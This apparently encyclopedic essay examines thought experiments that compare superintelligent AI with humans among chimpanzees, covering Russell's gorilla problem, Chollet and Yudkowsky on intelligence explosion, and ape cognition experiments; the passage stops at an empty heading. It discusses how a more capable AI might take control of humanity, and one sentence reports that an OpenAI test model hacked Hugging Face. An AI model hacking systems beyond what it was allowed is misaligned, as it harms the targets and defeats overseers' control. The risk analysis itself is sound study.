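# Thought experiments that put humans in the place of AI and chimpanzees in the place of humans

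## Why AI is compared with humans and chimpanzees

Writers on advanced AI often explain what it could mean for humanity by comparing humans with other apes. Humans are more intelligent than chimpanzees and gorillas, and the survival of those species now depends largely on what humans do. These writers argue that an AI much more intelligent than humans would be to us what we are to chimpanzees. This claim, the *ordinary comparison*, usually concerns superintelligence, a kind of AI not yet built that would far exceed the best humans at nearly all mental tasks.

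Some thought experiments, called *role reversals* here, put a human in the place of the AI and chimpanzees or small children in the place of humans. The reader then works out what the human could do in that position. The differences between versions matter because each takes something different away from the human or gives something different to the chimpanzees or children.

### Who makes the comparison

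The worry behind the comparison goes back at least to 1951, when the mathematician Alan Turing told an audience in Manchester that thinking machines would before long "outstrip our feeble powers" and at some stage take control. In *If We Succeed*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell (2022) quotes the lecture and sets out its reasoning in three steps: human intelligence gives humans power over the world and other species; humans will build systems with superhuman intelligence; and humans will then have to keep power forever over entities far more powerful than themselves. The comparison with apes is evidence for the first step.

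The philosopher Nick Bostrom compared AI and humans with humans and gorillas in a January 2015 radio interview, which KVPR's *Experts Petition To Keep Computers On Humanity's Side* (2015) gives in full. He pointed out that "the fate of the gorillas is now in our hands", although humans do not have stronger muscles or sharper claws. He attributed this to intelligence, and inferred that machines more intelligent than humans could be very powerful relative to them. He did not think the human brain was close to the limit of what is possible, and he expected machines to surpass human thinking much as a steam shovel outperforms human muscle. In his account, people do have one advantage, which is that they make the first move because they build the AI.

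In Russell's version, the gorillas represent both the engineers who create AI and the victims of it. In *Should We Fear Supersmart Robots?* (Scientific American, June 2016), Russell suggested that if gorillas had accidentally created humans, they would probably now wish they hadn't. He calls this the gorilla problem in his book *Human Compatible* (2019). In the passage that *Generative AI in Cybersecurity* (2024) quotes, the ancestors of gorillas accidentally produce the human lineage about ten million years ago, and their descendants have essentially no future "beyond that which we deign to allow".

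Russell drew a different lesson from chimpanzees in September 2026, when an interviewer asked him what losing control of AI might look like. According to NDTV's *On Risk From Superintelligence, Top AI Expert's Chimpanzee-Nukes Analogy*, he replied that people may not understand the danger until it is too late. Chimpanzees, he said, could not explain how humans might make them extinct, because they cannot comprehend anything like a nuclear weapon.

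Elon Musk, who founded the AI developer xAI, used the comparison in an episode of the biographer Walter Isaacson's podcast *The Builders* released on 20 October 2026. Musk finds it hard to imagine humans in control once there is a million times more digital intelligence than biological intelligence. According to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *马斯克发出惊人预言* (2026), he reasons that chimpanzees cannot give orders to humans, and that humans will struggle to make a far more intelligent AI obey theirs. Musk doubts that such an AI would want to rule, though. People do not usually interfere with the chimpanzees in the forest, and an AI might take as little interest in people. Semana's *Elon Musk propone cambiar las historias sobre inteligencia artificial* quotes him concluding, "I hope the AI is nice to us". Népszava's *Elon Musk* reports that he had already told another interviewer that summer that it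 is hard to picture the chimpanzee in charge.

Musk's argument mixes a difference in total quantity with a difference between individuals. "A million times" describes a total across all machines, which doesn't show whether any one machine differs from a person as a person differs from a chimpanzee. A forest with a million times as many chimpanzees would still contain only chimpanzees. The peaceful forest in his argument is also doubtful. In the earlier interview behind Axios' *Elon Musk*, he recalled that when one species of primate became much smarter than the rest, it pushed all the others into a very small habitat. A species that takes no interest in chimpanzees can still clear the trees they live in, so an indifferent AI would be less reassuring than the podcast version suggests.

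Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) cites similar arguments by Toby Ord and by Richard Ngo, who writes of a "second species argument". Carlsmith considers the argument from chimpanzees "suggestive, but far from airtight", partly because greater intelligence has not always put one species in charge of another.

### AI in late 2026

In his 2015 interview, Bostrom said he saw no danger for the moment, and in 2016 Russell thought there were probably decades in which to prepare. The discussion has since become more urgent. By February 2026, AI systems could win gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad, solve difficult open problems in mathematics on their own, and do much of the daily work of software engineers. In *You are no longer the smartest type of thing on Earth*, the commentator Noah Smith (2026) concluded from this that humans were no longer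 the most intelligent beings on the planet, or would lose that position within a couple of years. Smith compares AI to a tiger. People keep rabbits as pets and avoid tigers because they can restrain a rabbit, and until now nobody has had to apply the same reasoning to intelligence.

In September 2026, researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic and accused it and its rival OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, a lead researcher at Anthropic, put the chance that AI could kill all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. CBS News' *Humans are "close to being outsmarted" by superintelligence, AI expert says* reports both statements. It also reports that a model OpenAI was testing hacked another AI company, Hugging Face.

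Experts disagree about how far off superintelligence is. The AI Futures Project, a group led by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, estimates that it could emerge within one to ten years. Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute told CBS News that today's systems are nowhere near the general capabilities of humans. Mitchell and Smith may differ partly because Smith lists the hardest things AI can do, while Mitchell has in mind the full range of things people can do.

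### Turning the comparison round

A role reversal is a thought experiment that puts a human in the AI's place and a less capable creature in the human's place. The reason for the switch is similar to Russell's remark about nuclear weapons. The ordinary comparison puts the reader in the chimpanzee's position, where they cannot picture what the more capable party might do. A reader who tries to imagine a superintelligence's plans will come up with plans a human could think of, which are the wrong ones if the comparison holds.

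Nobody can imagine being a mind beyond human understanding, so these thought experiments ask readers to imagine being the most intelligent one in a group, which anyone can do and most adults have some practice at from looking after children. Readers can then ask concrete questions, such as what they would try first, what they would be missing, whether the chimpanzees could stop them, and whether the chimpanzees would notice in time. But readers must also assume that a superintelligence among humans would be in roughly the situation of a human among chimpanzees. That assumption needs checking case by case, since an AI has no body to feed and does not start life as an infant.

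The family has four cases. In the first, a human child is born and raised among chimpanzees, with a human brain but no human teachers. In the second, an able adult from the past is brought to the present, with a fully developed mind but no recent knowledge. In the third, an adult whose mind and education are intact is held prisoner by small children, who decide whether to open the door. In the fourth, the more capable mind does not exist yet, and a group of chimpanzees that sets out to build humans must decide beforehand how to keep control of them. Carlsmith touches on this last case when remarking that chimpanzees should be careful about building humans, if they had the choice.

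### Capacity, knowledge, capability and power

All these cases depend on one mind being "more intelligent" than another, and the phrase is too broad. Russell regards a single numerical scale of intelligence as useless for AI. In 2022 he gave the examples of a search engine, which remembers very well but cannot plan at all, and a chess program, for which the reverse is true. Mike Brock (2026), in *The Gorilla Is Not an Argument*, objects that calling a machine "smarter" packs several claims into "a comparative adjective": that it is better at some task, that it is therefore better in general, and that it could therefore pursue a future of its own choosing.

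Four words help to keep such claims apart, and a girl of seventeen who wants to drive can illustrate all of them.

*Capacity* is what a mind could learn and work out given time and teaching, as distinct from what it already knows. A girl who has never driven has the capacity to drive because she could learn with a few months of lessons, while the family dog could not learn with any number of them.

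*Knowledge* consists of the facts, skills and methods that a mind has acquired, mostly from others. The girl learns from an instructor how to change gear and what the road signs mean. She would have been slow to invent any of this alone.

*Capability* is what a mind can do now with its combined capacity, knowledge, tools and helpers. Once the girl has passed her driving test, she can take her grandmother to a hospital thirty miles away if she has a car. If the engine fails, her capability shrinks, even though her capacity and knowledge haven't changed.

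*Power* is the ability to bring about outcomes that others oppose. A girl wants to drive to a concert, but her parents are against it and have the keys. She stays at home, even though she is the only person in the house who can drive.

Russell similarly defines power as the ability to achieve one's objectives "regardless of the objectives and actions of others". Under either definition, a mind that is highly capable when nobody objects can have little power once somebody does.

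People arguing about AI often shift from one of the four to another. Brock cites two serious attempts to define intelligence, which pick out different things. The AI researcher François Chollet proposes to measure how efficiently a system acquires new skills, which is close to capacity, because training and prior knowledge can mask how well or badly a system handles what it has not met before. Bostrom's working definition concerns how well a system finds means to an end. A system trained on a library of books might do well by Bostrom's standard on familiar tasks but poorly by Chollet's. Musk described a case of capacity without much capability in the same podcast, as 钛媒体's *马斯克最新访谈* records. He said that dolphins and whales are highly intelligent, but that having no hands limits what they can do with their intelligence.

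A *capability gap* is a difference in what two minds or groups can do, whatever causes it. The gap between humans and chimpanzees is enormous, but it is hard to interpret because people today have greater capacity and also have schools, machines and billions of other people to work with. Carlsmith attributes the human power to transform the world to cognitive abilities together with inherited culture and technology, used collectively. He adds in a footnote that a single human without help or education would plausibly do worse than a chimpanzee in many environments. If so, the ordinary comparison cannot rest on what one human brain can do by itself, and anyone who uses it has to explain which part of the human advantage an AI would share.

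### What a thought experiment can do

A thought experiment can isolate a factor, for example by keeping the human brain but removing every teacher, which no researcher could ethically do to a child. It can also expose an assumption. Someone who expects the human to rule the chimpanzees within a month has to describe how, and the description may depend on fire or on a trap that the person once read about, neither of which an untaught human would know how to make. But a thought experiment cannot show how much of the human lead comes from the brain and how much from teaching. That is a question of fact, and a reader's sense of how the story would go mostly reflects what that reader already believed about chimpanzees and children. Brock makes a similar objection to Bostrom's gorilla, which illustrates helplessness without establishing which capacities would put a machine in that position over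 us. The same objection applies to the reversals. A human alone among chimpanzees may look harmless, perhaps because they lack words and tools, which an AI that has learned from human writing and works on human computers would have.

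## A human born among chimpanzees

In the simplest role reversal, a human infant grows up among chimpanzees, and the reader works out what the child could do there. In his 1999 book *The Cultural Origins of Human Cognition*, the psychologist Michael Tomasello described a similar case, a child who grows up on a desert island without any human contact and, as Duke Magazine's *What Makes Us Human* reports, behaves "very much like an ape". Tomasello and Moll (2010), in *The Gap is Social*, predict much the same for a child among chimpanzees. The child would still have the human aptitude for absorbing culture, but would find "nothing there to absorb".

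One contributor to the online discussion *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals* expected that if they had grown up among chimpanzees, "assuming this works", they would have had far less influence over the world.

The outcome depends largely on how old the human is, what they have learned, what they are carrying and whether other humans are there. It also depends on what counts as success, which could mean living to old age in the forest or clearing the forest for farmland, which took our species a very long time.

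This section assumes that the chimpanzees are wild but tolerate the human. Real chimpanzees might kill a strange baby or attack a strange adult, but if the human were killed on the first day, the thought experiment would show only that chimpanzees are strong.

### Four versions of the case

A newborn girl among chimpanzees would need luck to survive. Chimpanzee infants cling to their mother's fur, but a human newborn cannot, so a chimpanzee mother would have to carry her for many months and feed her for years. If she survives, she can learn from the chimpanzees which fruit is ripe, where the water is, and how to fish termites out of a mound with a stick. Her hands are more precise than theirs, and she may come up with a better stick.

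She will not speak, because nobody speaks to her. Chimpanzees use about 50 gestures for about 20 purposes, according to *Great ape enculturation studies* (Berio and Moore, 2023). She could learn those and perhaps invent a few more, but the others might never take them up. She is also unlikely to make fire, since she has never seen anyone do it and has no reason to expect it from rubbing sticks together for a long time. She is weaker than her companions and worse at climbing. Carlsmith's suggestion that a lone, untaught human would often do worse than a chimpanzee seems right here. She has full human capacity but very little knowledge and no power over anyone, and anything she does invent will probably be lost when she dies.

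Now suppose a forty-year-old engineer walks into the same forest with only the clothes she is wearing. She can think in language and plan for the dry season. She also knows that fire, farming and metal are possible, whereas earlier people had to search without knowing whether there was anything to find.

But knowing that bronze is copper and tin is little help to someone who can't recognise the ores or build a furnace. In the same online discussion, a contributor with a physics degree says they have no idea how to make bronze or stone tools, and doubts that the degree would help. The contributor also summarises *The Secret of Our Success*, in which the anthropologist Joseph Henrich describes European explorers dying in places where local people lived well, because the explorers lacked their knowledge. The engineer has no local people to learn from, so for the first few weeks her best teachers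 may be the chimpanzees, who know where to find food.

If she lasts a year, she may have a fire, a shelter and some sharpened poles. That is probably enough to keep chimpanzees out of her camp, but it gives her no way to make them do anything. AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* makes a similar point by comparing an imaginary Stone Age genius, Alice, who may struggle all day to get a pot of water, with Bob, an average American today who can order drinks from across the ocean. The engineer has Bob's education but now lives much as Alice did.

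Her position changes if she arrives by boat with an axe, a rifle, medicine, seeds and a good library. Miners and smelters she never has to meet made the steel in the axe, and she can look up how to set a snare or treat a fever. She now has power in the full sense, because she could fence off the best fruit trees or drive the group out of the valley. The chimpanzees could not tell what the rifle was for until she fired it.

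The engineer can still do only one person's work. AI Impacts points out that the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, took about a hundred thousand people several years, even with the mathematician John von Neumann among them. The engineer could read every book on nuclear physics and never build a bomb, because nobody is there to mine the uranium. Books also leave out much of what people learn by watching one another work. Her cartridges will run out, and the chimpanzees won't be able to use the library after she dies.

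The last version replaces the lone human with fifty newborn boys and girls, whom chimpanzees somehow bring up. The children have one another to communicate with, and they can later have children of their own and pass their inventions on to them. Deaf children in Nicaragua provide some evidence of what might happen. When new schools brought them together from the late 1970s, they developed a sign language that no teacher had taught them, and younger pupils made it more elaborate. However, those children lived in human families and had seen other people converse all their lives.

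Technology would come much more slowly. A contributor to the online discussion puts the origin of our species at about 200,000 years ago, farming at 12,000 and writing at 5,000, which means humans spent 94% of their history without farms. The fifty infants would start with even less than the first members of our species, who grew up among people who already had fire and stone tools. Another contributor notes that early humans already depended on cooking and grinding their food, which they had to learn from one another. The infants' digestive systems would be suited to cooked food, but nobody would be there to cook it. Fifty people may also be too few to maintain complex technology. According to the discussion, Henrich's book describes how some isolated populations lost the ability to make complex things such as boats after shrinking below a certain size.

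Psychologists disagree about how the first generation would behave, and Berio and Moore compare the views of Tomasello and Cecilia Heyes. Tomasello thinks humans evolved special abilities to imitate one another and to share goals and attention. If he is right, the fifty children would copy one another's lucky discoveries from the start. Heyes thinks evolution gave infants little more than a tendency to pay attention to other people, and that they acquire even imitation through the way adults treat them. On her view, the children's descendants would first have to develop the habits that make children good at copying, and might live much as apes do for many generations.

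People sometimes ask the same question about toddlers left on an island. Toddlers on their own would starve within days, so somebody has to supply food, perhaps with a machine that delivers meals and never speaks. Toddlers have also already picked up some culture, so only newborns would show what human brains do without any inherited culture. A child of two and a half knows hundreds of words and has seen people cook, draw and open doors with keys. A group of such children would bring the beginnings of a language, and a group of six-year-olds would bring a whole language, along with games, songs and stories.

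### Brain and upbringing in a table

The versions vary the kind of brain and what it receives from others. The most important thing it receives is *cumulative culture*, meaning knowledge and tools that each generation inherits and improves, so that they exceed what any individual could invent. A two-by-two table covers the combinations, with invented numbers representing capability on an imaginary scale.

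| Invented capability scores | Without cumulative culture | With cumulative culture |
|---|---|---|
| Chimpanzee brain | 1 | 3 |
| Human brain | 5 | 1,000 |

A wild chimpanzee scores 1. An ape that grows up among people scores 3, because it picks up some of what they know. The bonobo Kanzi, for example, reportedly learned to understand spoken English about as well as a two-and-a-half-year-old. The girl born among chimpanzees scores 5, and an ordinary person today scores 1,000.

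The capability gap between the wild chimpanzee and the modern person is 999 points. Starting from the chimpanzee, the share of the gap due to the brain depends on whether the brain or culture is changed first. Changing the brain first raises the score from 1 to 5, and adding culture then raises it to 1,000, so the brain contributes 4 points, or 0.4% of the gap. Adding culture first raises the score from 1 to 3, and changing the brain then raises it to 1,000, so the brain contributes 997 points, or 99.8%.

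Both calculations are correct. They differ because most of the gap appears only when a human brain is combined with cumulative culture. The brain alone adds 4 points and culture alone adds 2, while the remaining 993 require both. Splitting those 993 points equally would give the brain almost exactly half of the gap, but the equal split is an accounting convention rather than a finding about brains.

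The same thing happens whenever two factors multiply each other. Suppose that a human brain multiplies capability by 10 and culture multiplies it by 100. A chimpanzee then scores 1 without culture and 100 with it, while a human scores 10 and 1,000. The human brain adds 9 points without culture and 900 with it, but it makes the score ten times higher in both cases. In the first table, even the ratio changes. The human brain makes the score five times higher without culture and about 333 times higher with it, because a chimpanzee can take in so little of what people could teach it.

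Crivello, in *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants*, attributes 99% of a person's ability to control their environment to the century of their birth and less than 1% to their IQ. That may be roughly right for comparing one person with another, since even a clever medieval peasant had no antibiotics. But human brains differ from each other far less than they differ from chimpanzee brains, so we can't infer from this estimate that the human brain accounts for 1% of the human lead over other apes.

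It is better to ask what would happen if one thing changed. If a modern baby grew up without culture, 995 of the 1,000 points would disappear, compared with 997 if a chimpanzee took the baby's place in the same family. Because both losses are nearly total, evidence that humans are helpless without culture does not count against the importance of the brain.

The table also doesn't show where culture came from. Vinding (2020), in *Chimps, Humans, and AI*, writes that the human brain "does not accomplish much in isolation" and that human knowledge and technology grew out of exchanges between brains. In this account, early humans could probably have learned modern mathematics if someone had been there to teach it. Still, human brains eventually produced the culture in the right-hand column, which chimpanzee brains have not done. A child either receives culture or doesn't, but over thousands of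 generations culture is partly a product of brains, so the fifty infants start at 5 and their distant descendants might reach 1,000.

### Chollet's untaught human

The score of 5 became important in a dispute about AI in 2017. The AI researcher François Chollet published an essay, "The Impossibility of Intelligence Explosion". An *intelligence explosion* is a hypothetical process in which an AI slightly better than humans at designing AI designs a better one, and each new AI does the same until the latest is far beyond human intelligence. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on the dangers of advanced AI, answered the essay passage by passage in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017).

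Chollet argued that a brain is intelligent only as part of a larger system. He imagined putting a newly made human brain in the body of an octopus at the bottom of the sea. The brain has built-in expectations of hands that grab, a mouth that sucks and eyes in a moving head, and Chollet doubted that it would learn to use eight limbs or survive more than a few days. He also wrote that "a smart human raised in the jungle is but a hairless ape," and discussed feral children, who grow up without human care. In his account, they effectively become animals and can no longer learn human behaviour or language after they return to society.

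From this Chollet concluded that human intelligence lies mostly outside the brain, in a civilisation of books, computers, mathematics and other people. In a passage that Crivello quotes, he suggests that a scientist's thinking may contribute no more to a discovery than one transistor does to a chip. Trying to make an AI vastly more intelligent by improving only its "brain" would be like speeding up a factory's conveyor belt and expecting the rest of the production line to keep pace. Chollet expected that even a superhuman brain in a human body in today's world would probably achieve no more than a smart person does.

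### Feral and isolated children

Chollet admitted that the evidence on feral children is scarce, and it is also hard to interpret. The wild boy of Aveyron, one of the best-known cases, came out of the woods in southern France around 1800 and seems to have lived there alone for years. Another is Genie, an American girl whose father kept her shut in a room until she was thirteen. Both made some progress with teaching, but neither learned to speak as other people do.

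Such children lacked much more than culture. Genie suffered years of abuse as well as silence, and hunger, fear and confinement can harm a child's development on their own. Berio and Moore point out that researchers cannot separate the effects of missing culture from those of abuse, neglect and deprivation, and that reports of the most extreme cases may be exaggerated.

No tests of the children from before their isolation exist, so nobody knows what they were like then, either. Parents may have been more likely to abandon or hide a child who was slow to speak, in which case the disability would have come before the isolation. The physician Philippe Pinel, who examined the boy from Aveyron, thought he had been disabled from the start.

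Both problems tend to make the lack of culture look more harmful than it is. The girl among the chimpanzees has company, touch and enough to eat, so she might develop better than these children did. But some isolated children had spent their first years among people and may have kept something from that time, which would make the lack of culture look less harmful than it is.

The case of Ildefonso also complicates Chollet's claim that such people cannot recover. He was born deaf and reached adulthood without language, then learned to sign. But he had lived and worked among people, so he already had much of the rest of human culture. His case suggests that lacking language and lacking the rest of culture can have quite different effects, which the phrase "without culture" obscures.

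The cases make it likely that severe isolation in childhood does lasting damage, especially to language. They cannot show that a healthy child among friendly companions who had never been taught would think like an ape. Tomasello and Moll base that claim on their theory of how human thinking develops, which they support by comparing apes with young children who grew up in a culture.

### Yudkowsky's reply

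Yudkowsky challenged what Chollet inferred from the reports about feral children, not the reports themselves. He compared culture with light. The visual cortex, the part of the brain that processes sight, develops badly in a child who sees nothing, but it doesn't follow that light contains the ability to see or that the visual cortex starts as a blank slate. All our ancestors grew up with light, so evolution could produce a visual system that relies on light to finish developing. Yudkowsky thinks that if a tenth of them had grown up in complete darkness, the system might well have evolved to develop without light.

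Human children have nearly always grown up among other humans, so the brain had no need to evolve for any other upbringing. A child may therefore need company and teaching even if much of what makes humans intelligent is already in the brain. An AI would not have to share that need, since engineers can build things that never evolved, such as wheels in place of limbs.

This reply is enough to block Chollet's inference, because a system can fail completely without some input even if most of its complexity comes from something else. But the comparison with light fits some parts of human intelligence much better than others. Yudkowsky applies it to "basic intellectual control processes", which seems to mean general habits of directing one's own thinking. Culture may help these habits develop, as he suggests, in the way that light helps vision develop, but culture also supplies knowledge. An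 untaught child would not acquire long division or a method of smelting copper through ordinary development, because people had to work those out over many generations.

Yudkowsky's answer on the octopus was Laplace's rule of succession, a formula for learning how often a coin lands heads. After M heads and N tails, the rule gives the chance of heads on the next toss as (M + 1)/(M + N + 2). Someone who starts as if they had already seen 72 heads and 26 tails will put the chance of heads at 73/100, or 73%. If the coin really lands heads only 7% of the time, a thousand more tosses, 70 of them heads, will lower the estimate to 143/1,100, or 13%. Further tosses will bring it closer to 7%, whereas a rule that always gives 73% will never improve.

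The part of the brain that controls movement could resemble either rule. It might be able to control only human limbs, or it might start with human limbs as its first guess and learn from there. Yudkowsky considered this an open factual question but thought it mattered little, because people can use the rest of their intelligence to control things they didn't evolve to control, such as cars and planes. He expected that people at a console could learn to steer a robot octopus.

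That is probably true, but the people at the console are educated adults, and other people built the console. Chollet asked about a newly made brain with no upbringing. Yudkowsky's answer moves the human from the table's left-hand column to the right-hand one, where nobody doubts that humans are versatile.

His most forceful example was the board game Go. Players have built up knowledge of the game over many centuries, and future masters learn as children from stronger players. Yudkowsky thought that even the most talented person could not beat a professional of the lowest rank if they had to work out how to play well alone. AlphaGo, a program by the AI company DeepMind, began its training with a large collection of human games. Less than two years later, its successor AlphaGo Zero started without any and learned by playing against itself. After three days it was far better than any human.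 Yudkowsky wrote that human civilisation had also taught itself, and he saw no strong reason why a more general AI could not overtake human science in a similar way.

AlphaGo Zero is a counterexample to the claim that a single system can never overtake what a civilisation has learned about a subject. How far the result extends beyond Go is less clear. The rules of Go are fixed and completely known, and a computer can play a game in moments and determine the winner with certainty, so AlphaGo Zero could play millions of games in those three days. The engineer in the forest can't smelt millions of batches of ore, and each failed attempt takes her days of work. AlphaGo Zero also still depended on human culture, even though it learned without human games, since educated people gave it the rules and designed its learning method. The AI systems that do mathematics and write software today learned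 largely from human writing, so in this respect they are more like the first AlphaGo.

Yudkowsky also questioned how much large numbers of people add. In Kasparov versus the World, the chess champion Garry Kasparov won a single game against thousands of people who discussed their moves online, led by four chess masters. Yudkowsky took this as a sign that human brains combine inefficiently, because speech carries so little information between them. But Kasparov had himself learned from generations of earlier players. The fifty infants would need knowledge built up over generations far more than they would need a larger group.

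Chollet's evidence is about a human brain without culture (the fall from 1,000 to 5), but his conclusion is about a better brain with all of human culture available to it. That brain would need a third row in the table, and neither feral children nor a human in an octopus's body can show what number belongs there. Yudkowsky's evidence does apply to the third row, but only for one game, Go. AlphaGo Zero scored very high in the left-hand column, where a human would have scored close to nothing.

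## What experiments say about the difference between humans and chimpanzees

Nobody can raise a child among chimpanzees to check the invented scores in the table, so the evidence is indirect. Researchers have given apes and small children the same problems, raised apes in human homes, and studied whether chimpanzees can build on what other chimpanzees have worked out.

### The same tests for apes and toddlers

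*Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition* (Herrmann, Call and colleagues, 2007) tested two hypotheses about how human and ape intelligence differ. One is that humans simply have a better all-purpose brain, in which case children should beat apes by a similar margin at everything. The other is that evolution mainly gave humans a talent for learning from one another, in which case small children should be far ahead on social problems and roughly level on the rest. The researchers gave the same 16 tasks to 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans living in sanctuaries in Africa and Indonesia, and to 105 German children aged two and a half. The children had been talking for about a year and were years away from school.

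Ten of the tasks were about objects, such as keeping track of a reward while the experimenter moved the cups it might be under. The other six were about people, such as following someone's gaze or solving a problem after watching someone else solve it.

| Correct responses | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| All tasks about objects | 68% | 68% | 59% |
| All tasks about people | 74% | 36% | 33% |
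| Learning a solution by watching | 86% | 10% | 7% |
| Fetching a reward with a stick | 23% | 74% | 38% |

The chimpanzees did as well as the children on tasks involving objects but scored about half as high on social tasks. Herrmann and colleagues took this as strong support for the view that humans evolved special skills for acquiring culture, and that culture then transforms the rest of their thinking.

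Toddlers and chimpanzees scored about the same on tasks about objects, but this is weaker evidence of equal ability than it looks. One of the four cause-and-effect tasks, which counted for a quarter of the cause-and-effect score, was a single attempt to fetch a reward with a stick. Most of the toddlers failed, while most of the chimpanzees, who were ten years old on average, succeeded. On the other three tasks, the children averaged 80% and the chimpanzees 63%. Herrmann and colleagues acknowledge that the children's advantage may be in understanding hidden causes in general, including other people's thoughts.

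The ages also matter for the role reversal. A ten-year-old chimpanzee is nearly grown, while a child of two and a half has most of her development ahead of her, so a tie between them is weak evidence of how an untaught human adult would compare with an adult chimpanzee.

The tests may also be too coarse to detect large differences in intelligence. *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery* (Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer, 2012) reports that 18 macaques and baboons had results largely comparable with those of the apes. *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* reports that ravens, whose brains weigh about 14 grams, also performed similarly to great apes on a version of the tests. These results make it less surprising that chimpanzees can match toddlers on the tests.

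In *The mismeasure of ape social cognition*, Leavens, Bard and Hopkins (2017) object to the social results as well. They compare such studies with the intelligence tests that the US Army gave its recruits a century ago, on which recent immigrants did badly partly because they knew little English and few American customs. They examined nine studies that reported an advantage for children, including Herrmann's. In all nine, the apes and the children differed in where they took the tests, how researchers recruited them and what relevant experience they had. Unlike most captive apes, children spend every day with people who point at things. In one of the nine studies, the apes did worse than the children at finding objects by following a pointing finger, but the two apes raised in human surroundings did about as well as the children. *Empirical challenges from the comparative and developmental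 literature* adds that experimenters usually play with children before a test to put them at ease, but seldom do so with apes.

Some of these objections do little to weaken the study by Herrmann and colleagues. Cages or nervousness should have lowered the apes' scores on the object tasks too, and the children also had to work through a Plexiglas window. Inexperience with human gestures is a more serious problem because it would lower only the social scores.

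*Chimpanzees follow human pointing when attention is engaged* (Melis, Rossano and colleagues, August 2026) suggests that inattention is part of the explanation. The researchers tested nine chimpanzees from Ngamba Island in Uganda, one of the sanctuaries that Herrmann and colleagues had used. An experimenter pointed at one of two boxes, which contained tools the chimpanzee needed to get grapes. When the experimenter only pointed and looked, the chimpanzees chose the right box 53% of the time, about chance. When the experimenter also called the chimpanzee's name and imitated chimpanzee food grunts, they chose correctly 73% of the time. When the experimenter grunted and looked but didn't point, they chose correctly only 46% of the time, so the chimpanzees were using the gesture. Children score 64% on similar tests at 14 months and 77% at 18 months.

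The study tested only nine chimpanzees and cannot show whether the name or the grunts mattered more. Still, chimpanzees evidently fail some social tests because they are thinking about food and ignoring the human. This explanation is less convincing for the widest difference in the table, 86% against 10% on learning by watching, because Herrmann's experimenters waited until each animal faced them before starting.

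### A chimpanzee's memory for numerals

On one task, a chimpanzee seemed to outperform university students. In a study published in 2007, Sana Inoue and Tetsuro Matsuzawa of Kyoto University taught three chimpanzee mothers and their young the order of the numerals 1 to 9. Five numerals flashed on a touchscreen, then white squares covered them, and the chimpanzee had to touch the squares in numerical order. A young male called Ayumu got about 80% of the trials right even when the numerals were visible for only 210 milliseconds, which is too short to look around the screen. The students did about as well as Ayumu when they had 650 milliseconds, but fell to about 40% at 210 milliseconds.

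But Ayumu had practised far more than the students. In 2009 Alan Silberberg and David Kearns reported that two people matched Ayumu's accuracy after practising, and Peter Cook and Margaret Wilson reached a similar conclusion in 2010. Ayumu was also the best of the six chimpanzees, so the result shows what an exceptional, highly trained chimpanzee can do. The original comparison could not separate memory from training. Comparing a schooled adult with a wild chimpanzee has the same flaw, except that the human is the one with more training.

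### Building on what others have worked out

Scientific American's *Sharing the Wealth (of Knowledge)* describes a 2012 experiment in which Lewis Dean and colleagues used a three-level puzzle box to test for the beginnings of cumulative culture. Sliding a panel released a modest reward, sliding the panel and pressing a button released a better one, and the third level was harder still. Small groups of chimpanzees, capuchin monkeys and children aged three and four worked on the box. After thirty hours, one of the 33 chimpanzees had reached the third level. In five of the eight groups of children, at least two children reached it within two and a half hours.

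The children talked about the box, showed one another what to do, copied one another and gave away some of the stickers they won. The chimpanzees competed for the food, and some mothers snatched it from their own young. Dean and colleagues concluded that teaching, imitation and generosity allow human culture to accumulate.

The psychologist Robert Kurzban told Scientific American that this evidence is a correlation, and suggested repeating the experiment with children who were not allowed to speak. The primatologist Frans de Waal pointed out that a sticker is easier to give away than a grape, and that showing an animal lacks an ability is much harder than showing it has one. Causation may also run in both directions, since teaching becomes more worthwhile once a culture contains things that are hard to learn alone.

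Habit may hold chimpanzees back as well. In *Foundations of cumulative culture in apes*, chimpanzees learned a laborious way of getting a token out of a box and then saw another chimpanzee use a quicker one. Few switched until the researchers made the old method much less efficient, after which most of those who had seen the alternative adopted it. Children switch more readily. In *Cognitive flexibility supports the development of cumulative cultural learning in children*, Davis, Rawlings and colleagues (2022) studied 167 American children aged three to five, and most of those who had learned an inefficient method changed to a better one when they saw it.

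Some researchers go further and argue that chimpanzees don't inherit techniques at all. On this view, a chimpanzee who sees others fishing for termites learns where to look and what to pick up, but works out the technique alone. A group's techniques would therefore be limited to those a single member could invent.

van Leeuwen, DeTroy and colleagues (2024), in *Chimpanzees use social information to acquire a skill they fail to innovate*, put this to the test with 66 chimpanzees in two groups at a Zambian sanctuary. They installed a peanut dispenser that worked only if a chimpanzee fetched a wooden ball, pulled out a drawer, held it open, dropped the ball into it and let the drawer close. In three months, with about 75 balls lying around, no chimpanzee managed it. The researchers then trained one female in each group over eight days and let the others watch. Within two months, 14 more chimpanzees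 had learned the trick. Rachel needed to see it only nine times, while Renate watched it 406 times and never succeeded.

It is very unlikely that all 14 learners found the solution by chance just after their companions began to demonstrate it. But it is unclear whether they copied the whole sequence or only noticed that the balls belonged in the drawer and worked out the rest. The chimpanzees passed on a technique that came from people, and the study did not test whether they could improve it.

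Evidence from the wild is less direct. *Collective knowledge and the dynamics of culture in chimpanzees* gives the primatologist Christophe Boesch's argument that complicated local techniques, such as cracking nuts with stones or digging for underground honey, developed through small additions to simpler ones. Nobody observed these additions. Van Leeuwen and colleagues discuss a different study, in which wild chimpanzees with no tradition of nut-cracking had nuts and suitable stones for more than a year but never cracked a nut. This fits Boesch's argument, although critics reply that those chimpanzees may not have wanted the nuts.

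### Changing their minds

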